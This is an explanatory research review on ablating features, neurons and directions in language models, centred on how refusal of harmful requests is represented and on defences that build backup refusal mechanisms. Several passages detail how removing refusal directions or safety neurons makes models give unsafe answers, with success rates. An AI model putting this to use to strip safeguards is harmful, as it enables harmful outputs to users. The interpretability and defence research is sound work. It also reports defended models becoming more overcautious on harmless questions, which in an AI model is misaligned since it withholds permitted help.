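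They studied spelling, but harm has the same structure, because a request for a drug recipe is always also a harmful request. Suppose the drug feature in the example absorbs the general harm feature's contribution on such requests. The drug feature now adds 7, the chemical feature adds 3, and the general harm feature adds nothing, so ablating the general harm feature leaves the score at 10. Ablating the drug feature leaves 3, and the model stops refusing. A researcher might conclude that the model recognizes drugs but has no general representation of harm, even though more than half of the drug feature's contribution represents general harm.

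### Self-repair by later layers

In the cases so far, removing a feature left the rest of the network unchanged, but later layers read the altered residual stream and may respond to it. For example, the original example could also include a crime feature that is inactive while the general harm feature is active, but adds 3 to the score when a researcher removes the general harm feature. That removal would then lower the score from 10 to 9, a drop of 1 instead of 4. The drug and chemical features have no backup, so removing either one would still lower the score by 3. Ranking the three features by these drops would put the general harm feature last, even though it contributes the most.

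Researchers studying GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, reported backup attention heads that take over when others are removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind later made the first broad measurement of this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave a seven-billion-parameter model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport the baseball player Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each remaining layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts scores to probabilities.

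The researchers had expected that ablating an important layer would do at least as much damage as losing its direct contribution, and possibly more, since later layers might depend on it. It usually did less damage. In one example, after they ablated the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more than before. Some late MLPs that normally push down the top answer's logit pushed it down less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

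Dropout is an obvious possible explanation for the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because this training method switches off random parts of a network and so favors backups. But the DeepMind model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally damage parts of a network by accident, which would also favor backups, though they call this conjecture. They warn against concluding from a small ablation effect that a component is unimportant, since more important components may be better protected.

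Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text, with up to a million tokens per model, and ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers. They measured

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families. It was rarely complete and varied a great deal from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

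Some of this self-repair comes from how the model scales the residual stream. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If the divisor falls from 10 to 9, they grow by 11%. Rushing and Nanda very roughly estimate that this accounts for 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and cancel less when it is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined.

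"Repair" may therefore be too strong a word. Ablation puts a network into states that no real text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda caution that some apparent backup may be just an artifact of this. They suggest holding the divisor fixed during the ablation, or replacing a head's output with something more typical than zero. When interpreting a null result, though, the size of the apparent backup matters more than its cause, because the measured effect is too small either way.

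Layers also offset each other in an intact model. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. So if a layer adds 4 to a harm score and the next layer normally subtracts 1 in response, removing the first layer's whole contribution should lower the score by only 3. The effect was missing in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, so self-repair in GPT-2 must have other causes.

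None of these experiments removed SAE features or studied harm. McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect, and researchers have since looked for one in safety behaviour.

### The same information at other tokens

Ablating a feature at one token may have little effect if attention has already copied the information to another token. Chanin and colleagues observed this in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. After layer 17, ablating features at a word's token had little effect on the model's answer about the word's first letter, because attention had moved that information to the final token. They therefore could not measure absorption in the later layers.

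The opposite mistake is to ablate only at the token that receives the copied information. Suppose the three harm features activate at the word "methamphetamine", and attention copies their total of 10 to the final token of the prompt, where the model computes whether to refuse. If a researcher sets that total to 0 at the final token in layer 12, an attention head in layer 14 can restore it by copying it from "methamphetamine" again. Ablating the features at every token, before the first copy, avoids both problems but disturbs more of the computation.

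### A study that rejected single-feature ablation

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) gives two of these reasons for not using single-feature ablation at all. The researchers wanted to know how Gemma 3 4B represents its usual assistant character and the roles users assign to it, such as an English teacher and a talking dog. They needed to find out what each of several hundred SAE features did.

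Their first reason was that an SAE may split a representation across features or carry it redundantly, so removing one feature leaves others in place. They did not measure splitting in their own SAE, but assumed from work on other SAEs that a concept takes up two or three features. The second reason was that the same information is available to the model at more than one token, so it can still produce the behaviour from the remaining tokens. In a preliminary check, ablating one feature rarely changed the behaviour they believed it was tied to.

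They give no numbers for this check, and calling the result a false negative requires already being sure that the model relies on the feature. If that confidence came from steering, or from when the feature fires, the feature might be able to produce the behaviour without normally being responsible for it. The two reasons are sound, but the check does not show how often they apply.

The researchers instead steered in both directions, at twice each feature's highest activation. Adding a large amount of one feature can have a visible effect even if many others carry the same concept. But steering can easily produce false positives. When Danilov and colleagues steered with random directions, between 40% and 72% of them, depending on the layer, passed the same test for a consistent effect. Most of those effects were hard to characterize, and none resembled the effects of the features that bring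 out the assistant's character, so the main findings probably hold. But a positive steering result for one feature is not strong evidence by itself.

### Better tests

The simplest improvement is to use a continuous measure. In the original example, the refusal rate does not change when a researcher removes one feature, but the harm score falls by 3 or 4. In a real model, the nearest equivalent is usually a difference between logits, such as the logit of a word that begins a refusal minus the logit of a word that begins an answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend such measures because accuracy misses any effect that does not cross a threshold. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also favors them over counting how many answers flip.

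Probabilities are continuous too, but near 0 and 1 they change little even when the log-odds change a lot. When the probability of refusal falls by only 0.9 percentage points, from 99.9% to 99%, the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6. The choice of measure can therefore change which parts of a model seem to matter. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the last token of the subject's name looked much more important when measured by probability than by logit difference.

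*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows that ablating features can weaken a model's preference for the right answer while its accuracy stays high. GPT-2 small completed sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the SAE had features for particular recipients. Ablating one of these features lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.67 on average when that feature's recipient was the right answer. Ablating fifteen together lowered the average difference over all prompts from 3.71 to 3.33, but the model still got 98.4% of the answers right.

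The joint ablation is not a clean test of Munigety's conclusion that the network has redundant pathways for the task, though the conclusion may be true. Each feature tracks a different name, so when the answer is Mary, the features for Tom and Carol contribute little. Removing all fifteen is then closer to removing one relevant feature than to removing one feature and fourteen backups. The paper's rewording test matters more for null results. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features fired almost as strongly, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, so a feature that seems unimportant on one set of prompts may matter on another.

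Continuous scores may solve much of the threshold problem. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components cause the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But a network can also saturate. If something in the model capped the harm score at 6, removing any one of the three features would leave the score at 6, and a continuous measure would show no change either. Continuous scores also don't help with absorption, where the ablated feature was never active, and they can rank features in the wrong order when there is self-repair.

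#### Removing several features together

Joint ablation deals with these cases more directly if the set includes the backups. It needs a control, such as the random sets of the same size that Tiwari and colleagues used, because removing many features can damage a model whatever they represent. Choosing the set is the harder problem, because nobody can test every combination. A token with 300 active features has 44,850 possible pairs and almost 4.5 million possible groups of three.

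A repeated search takes less computation. The researcher removes one feature, leaves it out, and tests the others again. In the original example, removing the general harm feature changes nothing at first, but in the second round removing either of the others stops the refusal, which shows that all three matter. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this procedure for a translation model with 48 attention heads. Researchers pruned the heads with the smallest effects and re-evaluated the rest after each removal, in case they had compensated for the loss.

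The search can still mislead when there is self-repair. With the dormant crime feature in place, removing the general harm feature leaves a score of 9, removing the drug feature as well leaves 6, and only removing the chemical feature too brings the score down to 3. The search result is therefore that three removals are necessary. Two would have been enough, since removing only the drug and chemical features leaves 4 and does not activate the crime feature.

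#### Restoring features

Researchers can also insert activity from a harmful prompt into the model's run on a harmless one. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why this helps with an OR gate, a circuit where either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour. Removing one component has no effect because the other remains, but inserting either one into a run that lacks both produces the behaviour. With an AND gate, which needs both components, removing either one stops the behaviour, but inserting only one doesn't produce it.

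Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded from this in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that removal experiments alone cannot recover complete OR gates, and they proposed combining the two methods. Step-by-step removal can find part of an OR gate, but methods that estimate each component's effect from a gradient find none of it. Several studies of harm and refusal rank features or weights by such estimates, so their lists may leave out backups. Chen and colleagues also found that OR gates in language models typically connect backup paths for the same function, which is the kind of structure a search for redundant harm features aims to find.

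In the worked example, the model needs two of the three features to refuse, so the example is neither kind of gate. Inserting the general harm feature into a harmless request gives a score of 4, and the model still answers. Inserting features one at a time therefore fails here, just as removing them one at a time does, unless the researcher looks at the score or inserts features in pairs.

### One direction through all three features

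There is another way to remove everything at once, which does not require a list of features. Suppose the harm score is the activation's component along a direction r. Each feature's output vector has a part along r and a part of its own, so the drug feature writes 3r plus something specific to drugs. Adding the three gives

x·r = 4 + 3 + 3 = 10

Projecting out the direction r brings the score to 0, and the model stops refusing. The parts specific to drugs and chemicals are unchanged. Removing any single feature here would not be enough to stop the model from refusing.

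The projection does not depend on how an SAE divides up the activation. If the drug feature has absorbed the general harm feature's contribution, the total along r is still 10 and the projection still removes it. Self-repair and copying between tokens are still a problem if the researcher projects only once, because the crime feature could add another 3 along r in a later layer. Projecting throughout the network, as Arditi and colleagues did, avoids this.

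Projecting out r would work equally well if three hundred features wrote along r, so its success does not show that the model has only one harm feature, or even a few. But it works only if all of them write along r. If the chemical feature wrote its 3 along a second direction at right angles to r, and the model added the scores along the two directions, projecting out r would leave a score of 3.

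## Experiments that found backup features and neurons

Most of the evidence for backups so far comes from experiments on spelling, factual recall and ordinary text. In 2026, several groups looked for backups in how models handle harmful requests. They all measured refusals or unsafe answers, so their results are better evidence of how models refuse than of how they recognize harm.

### Features that wake up during ablation

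Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, ablated SAE features in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 861 harmful requests, they looked for a set of features whose joint removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Before ablation, Gemma gave harmful answers to 4 requests and Llama to 71. After ablation, Gemma did so for about 33% of the requests and Llama for about 70%. Across all requests, the sets contained 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama.

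The researchers then checked whether these features had been active on the requests before the ablation. In Gemma 1,656 of them were silent, and in Llama 77. Leaving the silent features out of the ablation reduced the number of requests with harmful answers from roughly 284 to 103 in Gemma and from roughly 603 to 372 in Llama, even though setting a silent feature to zero should change nothing. The drop shows that at least some of the silent features mattered. Others may be on the list by accident, because the researchers tested features in groups of five and one important feature could get the rest of its group included.

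Prakash and colleagues call compensation the "only plausible explanation". In their account, removing the active features causes inactive ones to activate and sustain the refusal, like the dormant crime feature in the worked example.

An apparent backup feature may instead be an ordinary part of refusal that acts late, without compensating for other features. It can be silent on every token of a request and then fire when the model writes "I'm sorry". If the ablation continues while the model writes its answer, including the feature removes that later activity, and leaving it out of the ablation preserves it. This is possible because refusal can build up during a reply, as Kompella and Mahajan found in Sarvam-30B.

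A follow-up experiment helps separate the two explanations. The researchers removed only the active features and recorded where the silent ones came on. In Llama, 74% of them came on at the system tokens, and about 97% of those came on at the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before both the request and the answer, so late firing cannot explain why those features came on there. In Gemma, the features came on at a range of tokens, and the opening marker had the largest share at only 16%. Late firing could still account for much of the Gemma result, and recording the same features while the unaltered model writes a refusal would show how much.

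The Llama result is also odd because a feature that becomes active at the opening marker after ablation can't be detecting harm in the request. No tokens come before this marker, so its activations are the same for harmful and harmless requests, as long as the experimenter ablates the same features. The feature may supply a general push towards refusal that carries over to later tokens, or the ablation may have disturbed the first token so much that unrelated features became active.

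To find out what the features do, Prakash and colleagues raised their activations at the opening marker while the models answered harmless questions. At moderate strengths, Gemma called meditation "a serious and potentially harmful practice", and at higher strengths it refused to discuss it. Llama only produced garbled sentences containing the word "no", so the link to refusal is stronger in Gemma. The evidence that silent features switch on is stronger in Llama.

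The researchers also removed equal numbers of randomly chosen active features, which produced no harmful answers in Llama and five in Gemma. This rules out general damage as the reason the chosen sets worked, but it doesn't control for the silent features. A closer control would add random silent features to the ablation, since those might also become active at the opening marker.

It is also unclear how much these features have to do with harm. Automatically generated descriptions linked most of the features in both models to programming and punctuation, and only some to harm or violence. When the researchers assigned Llama's features to types of harm based on which requests activated them, the assignments matched human labels only 13% of the time.

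#### Backups and chains

Prakash and colleagues later found additional active features that interact with the original ones. In Llama, removing only the new features produced harmful answers in 330 of 372 cases. It also switched off 12% of the active original features and reduced the activity of the rest by 81%. The two groups therefore behave more like successive steps in one mechanism than like independent backups, because removing only one of two backups would have left the refusal intact.

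In Gemma, removing only the new features produced harmful answers in only eight cases and did not weaken the original features. Removing the original features completely stopped the new ones from activating. A large pool of features that affect refusal can therefore include features that depend on others in the pool as well as backups, so its size alone does not measure redundancy.

### Searching again after each ablation

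A repeated search is a more direct way to find backups. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used this method on ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used "neuron" to mean any single number that an MLP or attention block computes. A neuron passed their test if setting it to its average value on safe requests made the model less likely to begin its reply with a refusal, by more than expected from a set of control neurons. They then kept the passing neurons fixed at their averages and searched the altered model again, for three rounds in all.

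The last two columns of the table show the drop in refusals, in percentage points, after ablating the neurons from all three rounds. The "similar" requests came from the datasets used in the search, and the "new" ones came from a different dataset.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Fall on similar requests | Fall on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76 | 22 | 7 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
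| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34 | 10 | 4 | 33.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55 | 26 | 11 | 15.5 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50 | 10 | 13 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 30 | 3 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50 | 55 | 25 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60 | 11 | 11 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43 | 21 | 13 | 18.5 | 11.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 64 | 29 | 30 | 17.5 | 2.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40 | 1 | 10 | 29.5 | 8.0 |

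The successive searches of Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 76, then 22, then 7 neurons. These counts suggest that refusal relies on a small core of neurons and two successively smaller sets of backups. The second search would have found nothing if refusal had no backups and the first search had found every relevant neuron. If refusal were spread evenly over a great many interchangeable neurons, each search should have found about as many as the one before.

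The results were less consistent in the other models. The number of neurons found fell in every round in only five of the ten, and the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B had more in the second round than in the first. Gemma-4-31B had as many in the third round as in the second, so a fourth round might well have revealed more. The totals of 48 to 130 neurons per model are therefore better read as minimums.

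Some of the later neurons may not be backups. About 2,000 candidates per model passed the initial screening, but the researchers could test only 500 in each round. Setting aside the confirmed neurons moved others up the list, and some of these may have affected refusal from the start. A true backup should have little effect on refusal in the intact model and a larger one once the core is removed. Li and colleagues measured the effect on refusal for all rounds together, so their results don't show whether the later neurons fit this pattern. The counts could also shrink because the search learns from refusals and gets weaker as each round leaves fewer of them.

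#### How much of refusal the neurons carry

On a separate set of 472 requests, chosen because at least eight of the ten models refused them, ablating the neurons lowered refusals by 43 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely between models. Ablating 48 neurons in Qwen3-VL-2B cut refusals from 93% to 6%, while ablating 100 in Qwen3.5-9B cut them only from 98% to 90%. Refusal seems to depend on a few neurons in the smaller model, but in the larger one it must also depend on something that the three rounds did not find.

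The ablation did little harm to the models' general ability. Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the seven models tested. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, changed by less than 2% in seven of the ten models and rose by 7.4% in the worst case.

Some of the neurons seem to control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In Gemma-4-31B, ablation reduced stock phrases such as "I cannot" by 23.5 percentage points on the new requests, but refusals, as judged by GPT-4o from the full replies, fell by only 2.0 points. The model mostly still declined, in different words. This is a natural result of searching for neurons that influence the first word of a reply. It also means that the decision to refuse could have backups even where the usual phrasing does not. On the set of 472 requests, however, the two measures fell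 by similar amounts in the same model.

#### Harm in images

Li and colleagues ran the same search with harmful images and a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. They found between zero and nine neurons per model. Removing these neurons had no consistent effect on new images, with changes in refusals ranging from a 7-point fall to a 24-point rise. Removing the neurons found with text lowered refusals of the same images by 20 points on average. Many weak visual signs of harm may feed into the same refusal neurons as text does, which would fit the view that detecting harm is more spread out than refusing.

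Li and colleagues also projected out directions at a single layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For text, removing five directions that separated harmful from safe inputs reduced stock refusals by 5 points, and removing a hundred reduced them by 7. For images, removing five directions reduced refusals by 33 points, and removing fifty reduced them by 53. They conclude that safety is concentrated in about five directions for text and at least fifty for images. The image result suggests a wider spread. The text effect barely grew after the first five directions, but this is weak evidence of concentration because most of the refusals survived and later layers may have restored what the projection removed.

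### Adding backups on purpose

If models already had plenty of backups for refusal, training them to build more should make little difference to ablation results. Researchers effectively tested this with three defences in 2026. For each, they trained a model to refuse harmful requests with part of its refusal mechanism removed, then compared the effects of ablation before and after training.

#### Backups across directions

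In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) trained a model over ten rounds. In each round, they found a direction that controlled refusal in the current model, projected it and all the earlier ones out of the activations, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests without them. On harmless requests, they left the activations unchanged and trained the model to stay close to its original answers.

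Before this training, projecting out a single refusal direction made four models give unsafe answers to 60% to 92% of harmful requests. Afterwards, the same test gave 0% to 1.5%. Projecting out a refusal direction found by a different method, which optimizes the direction for its effect, still produced 17% unsafe answers in Llama 3 8B, down from 93% before the training.

The most informative comparison is with a version of the training that removed only the latest direction in each round, so the model could still use the earlier ones. Both versions of Llama 3 8B ended up with five directions that, added one at a time, could each make the model refuse at least a fifth of harmless requests. By that measure, they looked about equally redundant. The difference in backups appeared only when Coalson and Hong projected out all ten directions together, which raised unsafe answers to 97% in the comparison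 version but to only 1% in the main one.

Any refusal that remains after ten directions are removed must come from something else. The last five directions hardly activate on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds may have produced mechanisms that no single direction captures. It would therefore be wrong to describe the ten directions as ten backups.

The model could also have learned to refuse whenever the directions were missing, because training removed them from all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Two results count against this. The comparison version had a similar clue and still failed, and the main method cut the average success rate of six jailbreaks from 28% to 1.6% with nothing removed. A more direct check would be to project the ten directions out of harmless requests and see whether the model refuses them.

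When the researchers supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, the trained Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers more than 80% of the time, so its new backups seem to protect the start of a reply more than its continuation. The trained models also became more cautious, answering an average of 80% of XSTest's harmless questions that sound alarming, compared with 92% before training.

#### Backups across neurons

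Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, spread refusal over neurons instead. During training, they kept the 8,000 MLP neurons that contributed most to refusal switched off, along with a random 15% of the others at each step so that refusal could not depend on a new small group. After training, they turned all the neurons back on and tested the models on 313 harmful requests.

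| Unsafe answers | Qwen2.5-7B before training | Qwen2.5-7B after training | Llama-3.2-3B before training | Llama-3.2-3B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 4% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Safety neurons removed | 89% | 3% | 56% | 2% |
| Refusal direction removed | 96% | 92% | 42% | 5% |

The training protected both models against the loss of neurons, but only Llama against the loss of a direction. In Qwen, refusal apparently became distributed across many more neurons but stayed localized in one direction, because those neurons still wrote along it.

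Xie and colleagues avoided the shortcut in the other defence by switching off the same neurons on harmless requests. With its safety neurons removed, the trained Qwen model still answered all the harmless test questions, so it was not refusing everything.

It is less clear that masking neurons during fine-tuning caused the improvement. After neuron removal, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave 279 unsafe answers out of 313, and the full method reduced this to 9. Plain fine-tuning, and versions that used only the fixed mask or only the random one, reduced it to between 21 and 38. Most of the improvement therefore came without combining the two masks, which was supposed to force refusal to spread.

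#### When the important neurons keep moving

Refusal training alone did much less in a third study. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) added their defence while fine-tuning models for other tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They repeatedly identified the neurons that best separated harmful from benign requests, switched them off, and trained the model to refuse without them. An extra training term kept the model's output similar with and without those neurons.

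After an attack that removes safety neurons, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 89% of harmful requests. Refusal training alone reduced this to 71%, and the full method reduced it to 4%. Training with neurons switched off but without the extra term reduced it only to 78%, so training the model to refuse without its usual neurons was evidently not enough here. This result may differ from that of Xie and colleagues because of the data or because of how much of the model each team trained. Gao and colleagues updated only a small set of added weights.

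The defence also worked better when the list of neurons was updated more often during training. After the attack, 29% of answers were unsafe with a fixed list, 26% with a list updated every 800 training steps, and 4% with one updated every 200 steps. This suggests that refusal moves to other neurons during training and can become concentrated there too. After five successive rounds of finding and removing safety neurons, 9% of answers were unsafe for the model defended with frequent updates, compared with 83% for the undefended model.

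Gao and colleagues also prove that their training lowers an upper bound on the success of neuron attacks, but the proof does not describe backups. It assumes that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons independently with probability α and needs to succeed with only one. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − α)ˢ

which grows as the number of safety neurons grows. If the neurons backed each other up, the attacker would have to disable all of them, and the chance would be αˢ. With α = 0.5 and ten neurons, the first formula gives 99.9% and the second 0.1%. The proof gets its improvement by treating the neurons switched off in training as out of the attacker's reach, although they are active again in the finished model. The ablation experiments are much better evidence that the training created backups.

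### Why refusal has so few backups by default

In all three studies, researchers trained the same networks to refuse even with important parts missing, usually with little loss of general ability. Ordinary chat models therefore have enough capacity for backup refusal mechanisms, and their refusal is probably concentrated because of what developers train for. Safety training rewards a model for refusing, and once one mechanism produces refusals reliably, adding a second does not increase the reward.

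One comparison by Xie and colleagues fits this explanation well. With no neurons removed, standard safety training reduced Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe answers from 14 out of 313 to none. With safety neurons removed, the trained model gave 245 unsafe answers, not far below the original model's 279. Training had made the model's behavior safer but had barely changed its dependence on a limited set of neurons.

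Ordinary models have some backups, but how far these can sustain refusal varies from model to model. Qwen3.5-9B still refused 90% of requests after losing the 100 neurons that Li and colleagues had found. When Xie and colleagues removed safety neurons, the original Phi-4 gave unsafe answers to 87% of requests, but the original Gemma 7B to only 20%. Coalson and Hong argue that any redundancy in ordinary models is not "functional", because removing one direction is enough to disable refusal. That fits the models they tested, but it is too strong as a general claim.

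Xie and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones while the 8,000 neurons most important for refusal were off in both cases. The models could learn this only if the rest of the network could distinguish the two kinds of request. Information about harm may therefore have been available well beyond the neurons that drive refusal, although the training could also have created new detectors. In their reply-inversion test, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request was harmful, but none of the three teams put that question to a model with parts removed.

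## What it proves when an ablation changes behaviour

If a model stops refusing after researchers remove a direction, that alone doesn't show that the direction held the model's knowledge of harm. The ablation may have erased the information that a request is harmful, or it may have left that information in place and cut its link to refusal. Or it may have damaged the model's abilities in general, including its ability to refuse.

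Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by counting refusals, but they can with other measurements, such as a new linear probe trained on the activations after the ablation.

| What the ablation did | Fresh probe for harm | Model's answer when asked if the request is harmful | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased harm | Fails | Wrong | Unchanged |
| Cut the link to refusal | Works | Right | Unchanged |
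| Damaged the model | Could go either way | Often wrong | Worse |

A probe can succeed by detecting wording rather than harm, and a model can fail the yes-or-no question while still recognizing harm, as Orgad and colleagues' pruned Qwen model apparently did.

### Refusals gone, moral knowledge intact

Reblitz-Richardson ran several of these checks in his September 2026 study of what refusal depends on. He removed the refusal direction from three chat models by editing their weights. He then counted refusals of harmful requests, gave the models 48 moral scenarios with a fixed choice of answers, and trained new probes to detect moral content in text.

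| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Moral judgments correct before | Moral judgments correct after | Probe accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 88% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60% | 100% |

In OLMo and Qwen, removing the refusal direction seems to have cut the link between moral judgment and refusal. The models stopped refusing completely, while their moral judgment changed no more than it did after the removal of random directions. Whatever these models use to tell right from wrong was therefore not stored along the refusal direction.

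Saying the same about harm would be a stretch. The probes separated morally loaded text from neutral text, which is a different task from recognizing a harmful request. That task was also too easy. A probe for moral content scored 100% at each of 25 stages of OLMo's training, so a representation could probably weaken a good deal before such a probe made a mistake.

Llama fits none of the three explanations neatly. With the refusal direction removed, about half of its refusals remained, and it got seven more of the 48 moral scenarios wrong. Removing random directions of matched size left its accuracy at about 75%, so general damage is an unlikely cause. When Reblitz-Richardson removed only half of the refusal direction, Llama's moral accuracy dropped by 8 points while its refusals stayed at 90%. Moral judgment in this model seems to depend on something the direction carries, though the 8-point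 drop is only four scenarios.

The method of removal also matters. In a separate experiment on OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson projected the refusal direction out of the activations after a single layer, without changing the weights. Refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text, while removing any of five random directions changed none of its decisions. So the same direction in the same model can appear either to be essential to refusal or to hold it back, depending on how the experimenter removes it.

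### What the refusal decision takes in

To find out what information refusal normally draws on, Reblitz-Richardson used patching, in which an experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another. He wrote pairs of requests with similar wording and opposite intent, such as planning how to embezzle from an employer and planning how to handle the employer's funds honestly. Copying activations from one request to its twin moves the model's state along the refusal direction. He then copied only the part of the difference that lay within k directions for moral content, and computed

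R(k) = effect of copying k directions / effect of copying everything

If the full copy moves the state by 0.08 along the refusal direction and the restricted copy moves it by 0.02, R is 0.25. He calculated the same ratio for a direction that tracks the model's moral judgments. In OLMo, the two came apart as he added directions:

| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R for moral judgment | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
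| R for refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Copying a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on harm, while moral judgment uses much broader content. That would explain why removing refusal left OLMo's moral judgment intact. But most of the effect on refusal came from directions that the study did not identify.

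In Llama, refusal drew on moral content as broadly as judgment did. At an earlier layer, the moral directions gave 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgment, compared with 0.59 for the harm direction alone. A refusal direction estimated in such a model would pick up moral content, so removing it would weaken moral judgment somewhat, as it did.

The samples are small for these conclusions. The OLMo result rests on 42 pairs of requests. In one comparison, judgment exceeded refusal by 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether the difference is real. At the layer he used for Llama, OLMo's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment, a much narrower gap than at its main layer. Qwen, with 19 pairs, fell between OLMo and Llama. These numbers also describe movement inside the network, and OLMo's replies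 offered little to check them against, because it refused only about 17% of even the most serious requests in a separate test.

### A harm direction that matters mostly in the middle

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, removed a harm direction rather than the refusal direction removed in the experiments above. They fitted a separate direction at each layer, ablated them one layer at a time, and counted refusals on 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse. The "peak" layer is the one where harmful prompts moved furthest along the harm direction in a single step.

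| Refusals | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 94.5% | 93.0% |
| Peak layer (in the middle of the network) | 61.0% | 58.5% |
| Early layer | 89.0% | 90.5% |
| Late layer | 88.0% | 86.5% |

Ablation at the peak layer reduced refusals from about 94% to about 60%. The paper's text gives the effects at early and late layers as 5 to 8 percentage points, but its table gives 2.5 to 6.5. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that the peak layer is where the model's safety behaviour is determined.

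The early result is weak support for this. In the first eight or so layers, activations for harmful prompts had almost no component along the harm direction, so the ablation had little to remove. The late result is more interesting because harmful prompts extended furthest along the direction in those layers, yet removing it hardly mattered, probably because the model had already used the information. Reblitz-Richardson saw something similar in Llama, where taking harmful content out of a request's activations weakened refusal at layers 8 to 14 but had no consistent effect at layer 16. A successful ablation at a middle layer therefore shows that later computation still depends on the direction there. The same information may be just as easy to find in layers where removing it has no effect.

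The models still refused about 60% of the prompts after the most effective ablation, possibly because other directions in the same layer carry information about harm, later layers recover it from other tokens, or some refusals are responses to the odd style of jailbreaks. The paper reports no ablation of random directions at the peak layer, so part of the 34-point drop could come from disturbing a sensitive part of the network. Some refusals should also remain for a mathematical reason, because the ablation probably did not erase the information about harm even within that layer.

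### What it takes to erase a label

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it and watching what changes. It found that a probe's accuracy in detecting a property does not correlate with how much the model's task depends on that property. But the test works only if the property is removed completely, and ablating a probe's direction usually leaves some of it behind.

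The two-dimensional example from earlier shows why. Suppose harmful requests have an average activation of (5, 5) and harmless ones (2, 1). Suppose the second number varies a lot from request to request, so a probe learns to use only the first, giving it the direction (1, 0). Ablating that direction leaves averages of (0, 5) and (0, 1), and a fresh probe can use the remaining difference of 4. Ablating (0.6, 0.8), the direction from one average to the other, leaves no difference between them.

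Mohammad and Bayazıt used a direction of the first kind. Their method, linear discriminant analysis, gives less weight to dimensions that vary a lot among requests with the same label. This improves detection, but projecting out the resulting direction generally leaves some difference between the averages. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that removing a probe's direction does not remove the information the probe detected, so the ablation result cannot show whether that information was necessary. It recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting the result.

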